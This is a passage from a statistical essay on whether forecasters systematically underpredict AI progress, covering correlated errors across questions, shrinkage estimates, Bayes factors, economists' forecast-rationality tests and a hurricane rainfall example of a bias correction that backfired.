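Researchers who combine experts' forecasts face a similar shortage of data. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, write that estimating how all the experts' errors vary together is often infeasible when the history is short relative to the number of experts. One shortcut they describe is to assume that the errors of every pair of experts are equally correlated. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* also describes how errors in estimating skill and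 correlation can make the combined forecast worse than one from a simpler method that ignores skill and correlation.

Someone who only wants a combined forecast can leave out the correlation, ρ, because when all the correlations are equal, the plain average is the best combination whatever ρ is. Judging bias does require ρ, because it determines how far to trust that average.

In practice someone has to judge ρ by hand. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) reports experiments on how people do this. Correlations that people estimated directly varied less than those derived from other methods, and averaging one person's results from several methods could improve them. The AI record can add little to such a judgement, so it seems better to report results for a range of ρ values than to defend one.

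| Error correlation (assumed) | Four misses are worth | Standard error of the average | Distance of 1.4 from zero, in standard errors | Chance of four positive misses without bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0.50 | 2.8 | 6% |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.69 | 2.0 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.79 | 1.8 | 20% |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.88 | 1.6 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.96 | 1.5 | 37% |

For the four misses, the exact value of ρ matters less than whether it is close to zero. As ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the misses' distance from zero falls only from 1.8 standard errors to 1.5, so settling whether ρ is 0.6 or 0.8 isn't worth much effort here.

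The correlation between errors matters far more for the record as a whole. Suppose the 173 scored questions were spread evenly over three periods, with errors independent between periods. They would be worth about 6 independent misses if the correlation within each period were ρ = 0.5, about 10 at 0.3, and about 26 at 0.1. The lower correlations are plausible for the full set, because it mixes AI tests with chip prices, paper counts and carbon capture, while the higher ones are plausible for language-model tests alone. The periods also overlap, and growth in computing affects all of them, which would lower all three figures.

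## Telling a lasting bias from one shared surprise

The superforecasters' four AI misses from the 2022 tournament average +1.4 standard deviations. How far to raise their next forecasts depends on how much of that 1.4 is lasting bias (b) rather than the round's shared surprise (s) or question-specific error (u).

### What one round can show

If the four u's average zero, b + s is 1.4 and the u's are −0.1 for MATH, +0.1 for MMLU, −0.6 for QuALITY and +0.6 for the olympiad question. A bias of 1.4 with no surprise fits these misses exactly, but so does a surprise of 1.4 with no bias, 0.7 of each, or a bias of 2.4 with a surprise of −1.0 (a slow period that partly hid the bias). Since every combination gives the same four misses, the right one can't be determined from the misses alone. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

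The misses limit b only if we assume a typical size for shared surprises. In the example, s has a standard deviation of 0.84 (the square root of the assumed error correlation, 0.7), so a surprise of 1.4 is uncommon and one of 3 is very unlikely. On that assumption, the 95% interval for b runs from −0.3 to 3.1. Even an unlimited number of questions with the same average miss would narrow it only to between −0.2 and 3.0. If shared surprises were typically twice as large, the interval for the four misses would run from −1.9 to 4.7. We can't tell from this round which size is right, because it contains only one shared surprise.

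### What further rounds add

If the forecasters see the first round's results before they forecast again, a second round has a new shared surprise s but the same bias b. The second average should be around 1.4 if the first round's 1.4 was all bias, and around zero if it was all surprise. With four more questions, the average would vary around either value with a standard deviation of 0.88, so deciding between them by whether it was above 0.7 would give the wrong answer about one time in five.

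With several rounds, the overall average estimates b, and the scatter between the rounds' averages shows how large the shared surprises are. Suppose there are three rounds like the example, with surprises that are independent from one round to the next. The variance of the overall average is a third of 0.775, or 0.258, so the standard error is 0.51. Four independent misses give a standard error of 0.50, so 12 questions spread over three rounds estimate b about as precisely as four unrelated questions.

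| Design (error correlation within a round assumed to be 0.7) | Misses | Worth this many independent misses |
|---|---|---|
| One round of 4 questions | 4 | 1.3 |
| One round of 12 questions | 12 | 1.4 |
| Three separate rounds of 4 questions | 12 | 3.9 |
| Four separate rounds of 1 question | 4 | 4.0 |
| Three rounds of 4 questions, with shared surprises correlated at 0.5 between rounds (assumed) | 12 | 2.0 |

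If all three rounds averaged +1.4, the overall average would be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. The four misses of 2022 would have been equally strong evidence if they had been independent.

A small bias takes much longer to find. If b is half a standard deviation, it takes about 12 rounds like these for the expected average to reach two standard errors from zero. At one round a year that is 12 years, and the stock analysts' changing bias suggests that b may not stay constant that long.

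### Rounds that overlap

Forecasts made at the same time are not separate rounds just because they have different due dates. The crowd in Steinhardt's 2021 contest forecast several years at once, and expected the best MATH score to be 21% by June 2023. The actual score was 69.6%. Scoring the contest year by year would give a miss of 38 points in 2022 and another of 49 points in 2023. But the crowd had expected a gain of about 8 points between the two dates, and the actual gain was about 19, so only 11 of the 49 points are new. The other 38 are the 2022 surprise counted again.

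Long horizons cause the same overlap even when people make new forecasts every year. Suppose each year brings one independent surprise of the same typical size, and a forecaster looks three years ahead. Each forecast's error is the sum of three years' surprises, and forecasts made a year apart share two of those years. Their errors therefore have a correlation of two thirds, even though the forecaster is unbiased and uses all available information. Three such forecasts, made in successive years, provide only as much information about bias as 1.4 independent ones. Many AI forecasts, including some in the 2022 tournament, look at least three years ahead.

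### How economists met the problem

Economists have studied this problem since at least the 1980s, using surveys in which many professionals forecast the same inflation figure. Runkle and Keane explain the standard test at an undergraduate level in *Are Economic Forecasts Rational?*. If forecasters correctly use the relevant information they have, their errors can't be predicted from that information. Forecasters with a lasting bias fail the test, because anyone who knows about the bias can predict their average error.

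One event can make every forecaster wrong at once. If oil prices jump, almost every inflation forecast for that quarter will be too low, and a test that treats 40 forecasters' errors as independent will find strong evidence of bias from that quarter alone. Keane and Runkle's *Testing the Rationality of Price Forecasts* (1990) used a method that stays valid when errors are correlated across forecasters. It did not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were rational, although most earlier studies had.

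The allowance for correlation may not explain all of that change. Keane and Runkle list three other reasons for it. They tested individuals' forecasts instead of group averages, compared them with the inflation figures as first published instead of later revisions, and used professionals who had a financial reason to say what they really expected. A later paper on stock analysts, *Are Financial Analysts Forecasts Of Corporate Profits Rational?* (1998), also fails to reject rationality as long as its tests allow for correlation between errors and one other complication. Neither result proves that the forecasters were unbiased, because a test that allows for correlation misses more real biases as well as finding fewer false ones.

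On the other side, *Experts' earning forecasts* covers a longer period, 1987 to 2004, and finds that analysts were so optimistic on average that assuming no change in a company's earnings gave slightly better forecasts a year ahead. It also finds that errors were correlated within some industries. Even the strongest common pattern did not cover the whole market, and errors on makers of food, drink and similar goods seemed unrelated to the rest. Similarly, a shared surprise in AI might raise scores on every language test without affecting robotics.

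### Predictable revisions

Forecasters often revise their forecasts before an event happens, and these revisions offer another way to look for bias. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 30% chance of arriving this year but already expects to raise this to 40% next month. They already have reason to believe 40%, so they should forecast 40% now. If a forecast uses all the available information, only news that nobody could predict should change it.

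A forecast can follow this rule and still climb steadily. If the milestone arrives, the forecast must rise from 30% to 100%, perhaps in a series of small steps. The rule concerns the average over all the ways events could go. A 30% forecast has a 30% chance of rising by 70 points and a 70% chance of falling by 30, so its expected change is zero. A tendency for rises to follow rises across many questions is therefore evidence that forecasters react too slowly, but a steady climb on one question is only weak evidence of this.

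Nordhaus and Durlauf, in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, show that a rational forecaster's successive revisions to a forecast of one event should fluctuate randomly, and they examine about 1,200 revisions from 1978 to 1982. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and found positively correlated revisions in 50 of 51 tests. The forecasters seem to have responded to news in several steps when they could have done so in one. If the 51 tests share years and forecasters, though, they provide less evidence than 51 independent tests would.

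A forecaster who has seen last year's outcomes has had the chance to correct whatever caused last year's misses. This year's shared surprise, s, is also new, so only bias or bad luck can explain another miss in the same direction. That miss is therefore stronger evidence of bias than one more question from last year's round would be. But misses can also recur, and revisions can look predictable, for at least four reasons other than forecaster bias.

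A group's average forecast can be predictably wrong even if no individual is biased. Suppose a test score will turn out 10 points above what everyone expects, and each forecaster receives a private hint of this that is as unreliable as their original estimate. Each should move halfway towards their hint. The hints average 10 points above the original forecast, so the group's average rises by 5 points and is still 5 points too low. No individual has made a mistake, yet a scorer who sees the group raise its forecast can predict that the outcome will be higher still. Most of the AI record consists of group medians, which will be too low repeatedly if they move slowly while the news keeps pointing towards faster progress. Raising the median may then be sensible, but its errors don't show that the individuals are biased.

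If a milestone has the same chance of arriving every year, each year without an arrival moves its median forecast date one year later. Anyone who looks only at questions that are still open will therefore see the dates slip later, even if the forecaster is perfect. Including the milestones that did arrive removes the appearance of bias.

A forecaster may also need time to learn how fast a trend is. Markov and Tamayo (2006), in *Predictability in Financial Analyst Forecast Errors*, argue that this can explain why stock analysts' errors in one quarter help to predict their errors in the next. Suppose a test score rises by an average of either 10 or 20 points a year, a forecaster thinks the two equally likely, and single years vary around the average with a standard deviation of 5 points. The forecaster predicts a rise of 15. If the true average is 20 and the score rises by exactly that, the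 first miss is +5. That result is 7.4 times as probable at the faster pace, so the next forecast is 18.8 and, if the score rises by 20 again, the next miss is +1.2. After another such year the miss is only +0.2. All three misses have the same sign, but the forecaster is unbiased, since a true average of 10 would have led to the same misses with the opposite sign. A learner's misses shrink, at least if the trend's pace stays constant, while a lasting bias produces misses of the same average size every round.

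Finally, the trend may change. A 2015 paper by Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that when professional forecasters raised their inflation forecasts, inflation tended to come in higher still. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, by Tabor and Roman Frydman, uses Survey of Professional Forecasters data from 1970 to 2021 and splits the sample into periods when inflation behaved differently. From 1980 to 2019, the longest period, the relationship was close to zero, with a slope of 0.07 and a standard error of 0.14. In the 1970s the slope was 1.12 with a standard error of 0.60, just short of significance. In 2020–21 it was significantly positive, but that period has only eight quarterly observations. So the pattern, which had looked permanent, came mostly from a few turbulent years.

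Tabor's explanation is that inflation changed in ways nobody could have foreseen, which can make even a rational forecaster's errors average above or below zero for a while. This is hard to refute, because one can always call a miss unforeseeable afterwards. But the warning applies directly to AI, where most of the evidence of underprediction comes from a few years of unusually rapid change.

### Ranges that were too narrow

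If stated ranges are too narrow, forecasters will make large misses in both directions. Suppose the superforecasters' ranges in the 2022 tournament were half as wide as they should have been. An unbiased group would have a round average at least 1.4 above or below zero 43% of the time, compared with 11% if the ranges were right.

The spread of the four misses can partly show whether the forecasters' ranges were too narrow. The misses have a standard deviation of 0.5 around their own average. If the ranges were half the proper width and the correlation were 0.7, that standard deviation would typically be 1.1, and it would be as small as 0.5 about one time in nine. So the forecasters seem to have allowed roughly enough for differences between tests. They may still have allowed too little for a change in the pace of the whole field, which can't be checked from one round. Forecasters who make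 this mistake will miss in one direction on nearly every question in a round, and perhaps in the other direction in the next.

A scorer who fills in a missing range with the spread of opinion among forecasters can badly overstate the size of a miss. *Experts' earning forecasts* finds that stock analysts' typical error was 3 to 10 times as large as their disagreement with one another. Dividing the error by that disagreement would make an ordinary miss of one standard deviation look like a miss of three to ten.

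The best data on AI forecasters' ranges come from the survey about 2025 that the website AI Digest ran. Respondents could add an 80% interval to each forecast. According to Epoch AI, the share of intervals that contained the outcome was:

- 87% for SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) and for RE-Bench (research engineering)
- 86% for OSWorld (computer use)
- 77% for FrontierMath (advanced mathematics)
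- 73% for public concern about AI
- 70% for Cybench (computer security)
- 58% for AI companies' revenue

About 77% of all the intervals contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%, so the ranges were not much too narrow overall. But there were only seven outcomes, however many people answered, and people who give an interval may be more careful than those who don't. The three questions with the lowest shares all had medians that were well off, too low for revenue and Cybench and too high for public concern.

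Narrow ranges are a better explanation for the 2021 contest. Two of the four outcomes for June 2022 fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals, both because progress was faster than forecast. The Hypermind software's cap on spread may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a forecast made without a cap was also too low. Steinhardt had paid the forecasting group Samotsvety to forecast the MATH score for 2026, and the score reached in June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

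### The forecasts of 2021 and 2022

Steinhardt made his own forecasts in July 2022, when the crowd's large miss on MATH was public, and his two standardised misses averaged only +0.12. If forecasters had a lasting bias of 1.4, two misses would average that low about 8% of the time. This is some evidence against a bias of that size, but it comes from one person, who had thought harder than most about why the crowd had missed.

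Participants in the 2022 tournament could revise their forecasts until the end of October, so they could also have seen the MATH result. Their forecasts of the best MATH score two years later were still too low. Unlike the 2021 crowd, they had been warned, so their miss is harder to blame on one surprise. But four months is not long to learn from a single result, and they could reasonably have suspected that a model with special training in mathematics was an exception.

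### The 2025 round

The AI Digest respondents made their end-of-2025 forecasts around the start of that year, more than two years after the MATH surprise. By then they had seen much more evidence of fast progress, and most expected very advanced AI within 15 years. Their medians were close on two of the five tests, too low on two and too high on one. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the group's test-score forecasts as about right overall. Three of that organisation's staff took part under their own names. Relative to other respondents, they did worst on tests where they had overestimated progress.

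Respondents forecast $16 billion in combined revenue for three AI companies, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the miss came from the questionnaire, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that relied on an OpenAI number from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true figure at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. That error is specific to this question and wouldn't recur in a better survey. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple, when it grew about 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion. On public concern, the forecast was too high. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

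Cotra, who came third in the survey, overestimated nearly every test score. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she names FrontierMath as the exception, because she registered her forecast about a week before OpenAI announced o3. She also expected revenue of about $17 billion. She answered the same questions at the same time as the other forecasters, so her forecasts do not count as a second round.

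After o3's surprising result on FrontierMath, the survey's median forecast went from about 30% below the eventual score to about 10% above it, which Epoch AI describes as slight overcorrection. The analyst who wrote Epoch AI's review had overestimated by more, expecting in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50% by December, but it ended at 40.7%. At least on this one test, forecasters adjusted slightly too much to the news, whereas Nordhaus's forecasters adjusted too slowly.

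### The 2026 round so far

Forecasts for 2026 have been too low more often. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked them to forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, reaching the 2030 forecast before 2026 began. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

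The evidence is weaker than it looks. As a reader pointed out, that set had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them, with no single model solving more than one. A model that can solve 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in 20. The record is the best score from many models, so the chance that at least one of them gets lucky is higher than that. The panel's forecast still counts as too low, because the question was about the best score, not the model's typical ability.

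In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, scores his own forecasts. He expected 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, well above the average of any group on the panel. He gives the score at the end of 2025 as 53%, presumably on different problems from the institute's 33%. On FrontierMath he expected 32% by the end of 2026, but AI systems reached 94% by September. For the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time, most panellists expected 3 hours by the end of 2026, and AI passed that in April. Todd's forecast of 6 hours seems on track. Three of the five forecasts he scores were within his stated intervals, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

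An unforeseeable acceleration can't fully explain the FrontierMath miss. The AI Digest respondents correctly forecast 40% for the end of 2025. Several months later Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, forecast a lower score for a date a year further on. A surprise in the world affects everyone who forecasts the same outcome, so a difference between two groups' errors must come from the forecasters or from the information the organisers gave them. That information may explain some of the difference here, because the survey's starting point of 24% was OpenAI's own measurement, and Epoch AI's measurements of the same model were nearer 19%.

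Todd blames a large part of his misses on the trend. AI capabilities had improved faster since 2024, and early in 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would continue or revert to the old average, so he often forecast something halfway between. The faster pace continued, and his forecasts were too low. If it had reverted, they would have been too high. The learner in the invented example faced the same problem. Todd also names a mistake that does look like a bias. He treated a rise from 10% to 12% as equivalent to a rise from 2% to 4%, but on a logarithmic scale the equivalent is a rise from 10% to 20%. Anyone who makes that mistake will underpredict gains from low scores on every new test until someone points it out. Todd says he had corrected both problems by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

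Cotra's forecasts from mid-January 2026 come after the correction Todd describes. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. In an August review on Planned Obsolescence (2026), she judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics well ahead and logistics and video roughly on track. But AI had clearly done only two of the ten tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem in the 2026 olympiad. She thought it had probably done a third, making a simple visual novel, and had met "in spirit" a fourth, producing research good enough for a top mathematics journal. If each task had a constant daily chance of arriving, her probabilities imply about four arrivals by mid-August. Progress that speeds up during the year would lower that number, so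 two to four arrivals could fit her forecasts or be slightly ahead of them. She also noted that she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which are easier for AI.

Revenue is the quantity that forecasters have underestimated for two years running. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and that it had reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Cotra, who had seen the 2025 result, gave a median forecast of $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together in December 2026, with an 80th percentile of $300 billion. Revenue will probably exceed her median too, but stay within her range. Todd's own median was $225 billion, and he thinks it may prove too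 high.

These assessments all came before the end of the year, so they reveal forecasts that were too low sooner than forecasts that were too high. Some forecasts that now look on track will probably turn out too high, which would make the 2026 round look more balanced.

### How many of the rounds are separate

| Forecasts made | Outcomes judged | Forecasters | Result on AI test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
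| 2021 | mid-2022 | contest crowd | three of four too low, two of them far too low |
| July 2022 | mid-2023 | Steinhardt alone | one slightly too high, one somewhat too low |
| mid to late 2022 | 2024 to mid-2025 | 2022 tournament | all too low |
| around the start of 2025 | end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents, including Cotra | two close, two too low, one too high |
| August 2025 to January 2026 | 2026, unfinished | LEAP panel, Todd, Cotra | mostly too low so far, especially in mathematics |

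The table has five rows but at most four separate rounds, the ones judged in 2022, 2023, 2025 and 2026. The tournament's period includes the whole of Steinhardt's, and the 2024 results build on the same run of language models that surprised the contest crowd. In the last row, Todd was a member of the panel, and he, the other panellists and Cotra were forecasting many of the same developments. The 2025 and 2026 rounds cover different years, but both depended on whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. If that trend counts as one surprise, the count is closer to three.

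Two of those four rounds were clearly on the fast side, provided 2026 ends as it has begun, and none was clearly on the slow side. The estimates below assume that "clearly" means an average error of more than 0.7 standard deviations, that each round has four questions, and that the error correlation is again 0.7. Unbiased forecasters would see at least two clearly fast rounds out of four, and no clearly slow ones, about one time in nine. Forecasters with a lasting bias of half a standard deviation would see this about two times in five. The record is therefore more likely under a bias of that size than under none, but by less than a factor of four. The calculation treats a contest crowd, one academic, a self-selected group of AI enthusiasts and a panel of experts as if they all had the same bias b.

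## Shrinking the estimate toward no bias

Correcting the superforecasters' next AI forecasts requires a single estimate of their bias, b. Their average miss in the 2022 tournament, +1.4 standard deviations, probably overestimates b, partly because people paid attention to it for its size.

### Why a striking average exaggerates

Suppose a thousand groups of forecasters each answer four questions in one round, with the example's error correlation of 0.7. Assume that the groups' true biases average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.5. Luck adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.88, so the groups' average misses have a standard deviation of about 1.01. If people write only about groups whose average miss is above +1, they will write about roughly 160 groups. Those groups' average miss is 1.5, but their true bias averages only 0.37. Three quarters of their average miss was luck,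 and in the next round it will fall to about 0.37.

Over all thousand groups, the raw averages are neither too high nor too low. The exaggeration comes from picking out the groups with large misses. Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the object's value. The 2022 tournament is open to the same problem, since people cite its AI questions as evidence of bias because all four outcomes fell on one side.

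### The weight to give the record

We shrink the estimate by multiplying the average miss m by a weight w between 0 and 1. To find the best weight, we write m = b + e, where b is the bias and e is the part that would not recur (the shared surprise and the average question-specific error). We call the variance of this part V. We also need a prior for b, which is a distribution of its plausible values before we see the record. Here the prior has a mean of zero and a variance of τ².

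If we estimate the bias as w × m, our error is w × e − (1 − w) × b. Since b and e are unrelated and both average zero, the expected squared error is w²V + (1 − w)²τ². A larger w lets in more luck, and a smaller one discards more of the real bias. The total is smallest when wV = (1 − w)τ², which gives:

w = τ² / (τ² + V)

The weight w is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the variance of the average. If the prior and the errors are both normal, w × m is also the mean of the updated distribution for b.

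The running example also assumes a prior standard deviation of 0.5, so τ² = 0.25. If the four misses are independent, V is also 0.25, the weight is one half and the estimated bias is 0.70. If ρ = 0.7, V is 0.775, the weight is 0.24 and the estimate is 0.34. Even an unlimited number of questions from the same round, with the same average miss, would raise the estimate only to 0.37. Two more rounds with the same average would double it from 0.34 to 0.69.

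A new forecast with an assumed median of 60 and an assumed standard deviation of 15 points illustrates the effect.

- With no shrinkage, the median rises by 21 points, to 81.
- With shrinkage and independent misses, it rises by about 10, to 70.
- With shrinkage and ρ = 0.7, it rises by about 5, to 65.

The standard deviation should also grow from 15 to about 16.4 in the last case, because the size of the bias is uncertain.

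If the assumptions are right, correcting the forecast in full can be worse than not correcting it. At ρ = 0.7, leaving the forecast alone adds an expected squared error of 0.25, in squared standard deviations, because the bias remains. Correcting by the whole 1.4 adds 0.775 instead, about three times as much, and the shrunken correction adds 0.19. With four independent misses, the full correction and no correction would add the same expected error.

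### The Bayes factor

Shrinkage estimates the size of the bias, and the Bayes factor measures how strongly the misses indicate that there is one. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data if there is a bias divided by its probability if there is none. In the coin example, it was 16 for four separate tosses and 2 for one toss that all four friends watched.

Without bias, the average miss follows a bell curve centered on zero with variance V. If the bias is drawn from the prior, the curve is still centered on zero but its variance is V + τ². The Bayes factor is the height of the second curve divided by the height of the first, both measured at the observed average miss of 1.4. For independent misses, the heights are 0.079 with bias and 0.016 without, a ratio of about 5. At ρ = 0.7, they are 0.151 and 0.128, a ratio of about 1.2. Starting from even odds, the probability of a bias rises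 to 83% if the misses are independent but only 54% if ρ = 0.7.

These figures allow for bias in either direction. If the rival hypothesis allows only underprediction, they rise to about 10 and 1.9. At ρ = 0.7, the largest possible factor is 3.5, for a bias of exactly 1.4, but nobody would have proposed that bias without seeing the misses first.

Putting some probability on a bias of exactly zero shrinks the estimate further than a prior centred on zero does alone. Someone who gives half their probability to no bias and half to the prior above should estimate the bias at 0.18 when ρ = 0.7, which moves the forecast by less than 3 points.

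### How much the prior decides

All of these results depend on the assumed prior standard deviation of 0.5. The table shows the same calculation with standard deviations of 0.25 and 1.

| Prior standard deviation (assumed) | Estimated bias, independent misses | Estimated bias, ρ = 0.7 | Rise in the forecast, ρ = 0.7 | Bayes factor, independent | Bayes factor, ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 1.6 points | 2.0 | 1.1 |
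| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 5.1 points | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| 1.0 | 1.12 | 0.79 | 11.8 points | 10.3 | 1.3 |

At ρ = 0.7, the correction depends more on the prior than on the misses. Two people who agree on every fact about the tournament can apply corrections that differ sevenfold. They can't use the tournament to settle their disagreement, because the observed average is only about 1.3 times as probable under the widest of these priors as under the narrowest.

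The choice of prior standard deviation has to rest on what biases are plausible in general. With a value of 1.0, about a third of forecaster groups would have a bias of more than one standard deviation, so at least 84% of outcomes would land on the same side of their medians. That seems too many groups for people with good track records. With 0.25, only about one group in 20 would have a bias above half a standard deviation, which is probably too few, given how often researchers have found sizeable biases in other fields. A value near 0.5 looks reasonable, but nobody has measured it for AI forecasters. One could estimate it from the spread of biases across many groups, and then shrink each group's estimate toward the average across groups instead of zero.

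### Should the default be zero?

A forecaster who states a median is claiming that the outcome is equally likely to fall on either side of it. Centring the prior on zero bias means accepting that claim until the record contradicts it. Older AI records also give this some support. Alexander's first verdict on the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey was that the experts had got the overall pace "just right", and the Metaculus tournament's total was balanced too. But in both cases errors in opposite directions cancelled out, so these totals are weak evidence that forecasts of test scores alone are unbiased.

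A better argument for estimating zero bias is that forecasters read about their own misses. If they have already raised their forecasts, an outsider who adds a correction counts the same evidence twice. Steinhardt's July 2022 forecast for MATH, which he had already adjusted upwards, needed no further correction. Epoch AI's reviewer similarly advised that forecasters as a whole should not update much from having overshot. But adjustment can be incomplete. The LEAP panel had years of surprises to learn from, and its forecasts for 2026 have still mostly been too low on mathematics and programming. Ideally, an observer would ask forecasters what they had already corrected for, as Todd explained when reviewing his own forecasts, and then score only the forecasts they made afterwards.

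One objection to centring the prior on zero is that it assumes underprediction of AI progress was no more likely than overprediction before anyone looked. Someone may have good reason to think otherwise, for instance because people tend to extend compounding growth in a straight line. Centring the prior on +0.3 instead (an assumed figure), with the rest of the example unchanged, raises the estimate at ρ = 0.7 from 0.34 to 0.57 and moves the forecast by 8.5 points.

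Centring the prior on +0.3 is legitimate only if that number comes from something other than the misses being analysed. Otherwise the same four results are counted twice. Evidence from other fields suggests that biases are common but don't all point in one direction. Stock analysts overestimated company earnings, and the tournament's superforecasters overestimated carbon capture. That supports a wider prior, still centred on zero. The straight-line mechanism is more specific to AI. It fits the superforecasters' low forecasts of training spending, but not the Metaculus crowd's overestimate of growth in computing. On this evidence I would keep the centre close to zero, though a small positive value is defensible for quantities that have been compounding for years.

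The shape of the prior matters as well as its centre. A bell-shaped prior gives very large biases almost no probability, so it shrinks a huge miss by the same fraction as a small one. A heavy-tailed prior gives them more probability. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a group's bias comes from the usual distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a 10% chance that it comes from one with a standard deviation of 2. At ρ = 0.7, an average miss of 3 then gives an estimated bias of 1.8, compared with 0.7 under the bell-shaped prior. So an analyst who expects most forecasters to be nearly unbiased, and a few to be badly wrong, can shrink a very large miss only slightly.

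The average miss in the example is not that large. At 1.4, with a standard error of 0.88, the heavy-tailed prior gives an estimated bias of 0.42 instead of 0.34, which adds about one point to the forecast. Shared surprises can also have heavy tails, which has the opposite effect. If the prior for the bias stays bell-shaped but one round in ten brings a surprise with a standard deviation of 3 (assumed), an average miss of 3 gives an estimated bias of only 0.31. That is about the same as a miss of 1.4 gives, because the most likely explanation for the larger miss is an extraordinary period. AI has had at least one candidate for such a period, the arrival of capable language models, so there is no obvious reason to allow heavy tails for the bias but not for the surprise.

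### What the misses imply for advanced AI

Some people who discussed the 2022 results concluded that advanced AI would probably also arrive sooner than forecast, since the forecasts had all been too slow. If we assume in the running example that a forecast of the arrival date is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 15 years, correcting for a bias of 0.34 moves the date about 5 years earlier, while correcting for the raw average would move it 21 years earlier.

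Even the 5-year correction assumes that forecasters' bias about test scores carries over fully to their dates for advanced AI. Epoch AI found that survey respondents who expected human-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to forecast higher test scores for 2025 than those who expected it later. But Epoch AI points out that a person can expect advanced AI late without expecting slow progress on tests, if they think the tests are a poor measure of how close it is. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two biases halves the correction to about 2.5 years.

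Anyone who still relies on an unrevised forecast from 2022 should raise it by far more than one made this year. The calculation attributes 0.34 standard deviations of the average miss to bias and about 0.96 to the shared surprise, and both affect a 2022 forecast that is still open. If its question is fully exposed to the same surprise, the forecast should rise by 1.3 standard deviations, or nearly 20 points in the example.

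Others drew the opposite lesson from the same misses. They argued that detailed forecasts about AI had proved unreliable, so people should rely less on them and more on general rates of technological progress, such as how long earlier technical challenges took to solve. A crude average over many technologies has the advantage of not depending on anyone's theory of AI, but using one is a better response to erratic misses than to misses in a single direction. If the detailed forecasts were too slow and general rates imply even slower progress, switching to the general rates makes the error bigger. The tournament's teams had already partly made this switch when they argued that very high growth rates usually revert to the mean, which led them to forecast too little spending on training.

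Defenders of general rates can answer that people tend to overreact to a single period of fast progress, and that many past technologies sped up and then stalled. This supports shrinkage, and the formula already allows for it. The two camps also rely on different histories, one of technology in general and the other of AI. Extending AI's own recent trend is a simple method that ignores detailed theories, and in the 2022 tournament it did as well as individual forecasters over all the questions. So distrust of detailed forecasts doesn't by itself favour the general rate of technological progress over AI's own rate.

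### A bias that was better left alone

Rainfall forecasts for hurricanes and tropical storms provide a test of whether correcting a bias helps. Walsh, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *A Bayesian Hierarchical Model Framework to Quantify Uncertainty of Tropical Cyclone Precipitation*, studied an American weather model's forecasts of the rain that falls in the 24 hours around landfall. They estimated the model's bias from 47 storms between 2004 and 2017, with 308,013 measurements on a grid of points about 12 kilometres apart. They defined an error as the observed rain minus the forecast, the sign convention used here, and averaged the errors at each point. On the resulting map, the model seemed to forecast too much rain along the Appalachians and in southern Texas, and too little in north-eastern Florida.

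They then tested the correction on six storms from 2018 and 2019, across 90 watersheds. They used the logarithmic score, which sums the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the rain that fell, so higher is better. Their best method scored −12,313 when it assumed no bias and −13,303 when it corrected for the estimated bias. All four of the ways they tried to model the uncertainty scored better without the correction. The best forecast came from a method that assumed no bias in 88 of the 90 watersheds.

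The formula above gives the likely explanation. Each of the 26,399 points had its own bias to estimate, and neighbouring points got their rain from the same few storms. Hundreds of thousands of measurements therefore provided little independent evidence about any one place, and the averages mostly described the storms that had happened to pass over it. Shrinkage should have helped, but Walsh and colleagues also tried a prior centred on zero, in a many-variable version of the formula, and it still did worse than assuming no bias. A shrunken estimate can be worse than zero if the prior is too wide, and they had estimated the width of their prior from the same averages.

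The result rests on only six test storms, and the 90 watersheds are far from 90 independent trials. The AI case also involves one bias or a handful of them, instead of thousands. Still, the analysts had 47 storms, while the AI record has perhaps four separate rounds.

### A bias worth correcting

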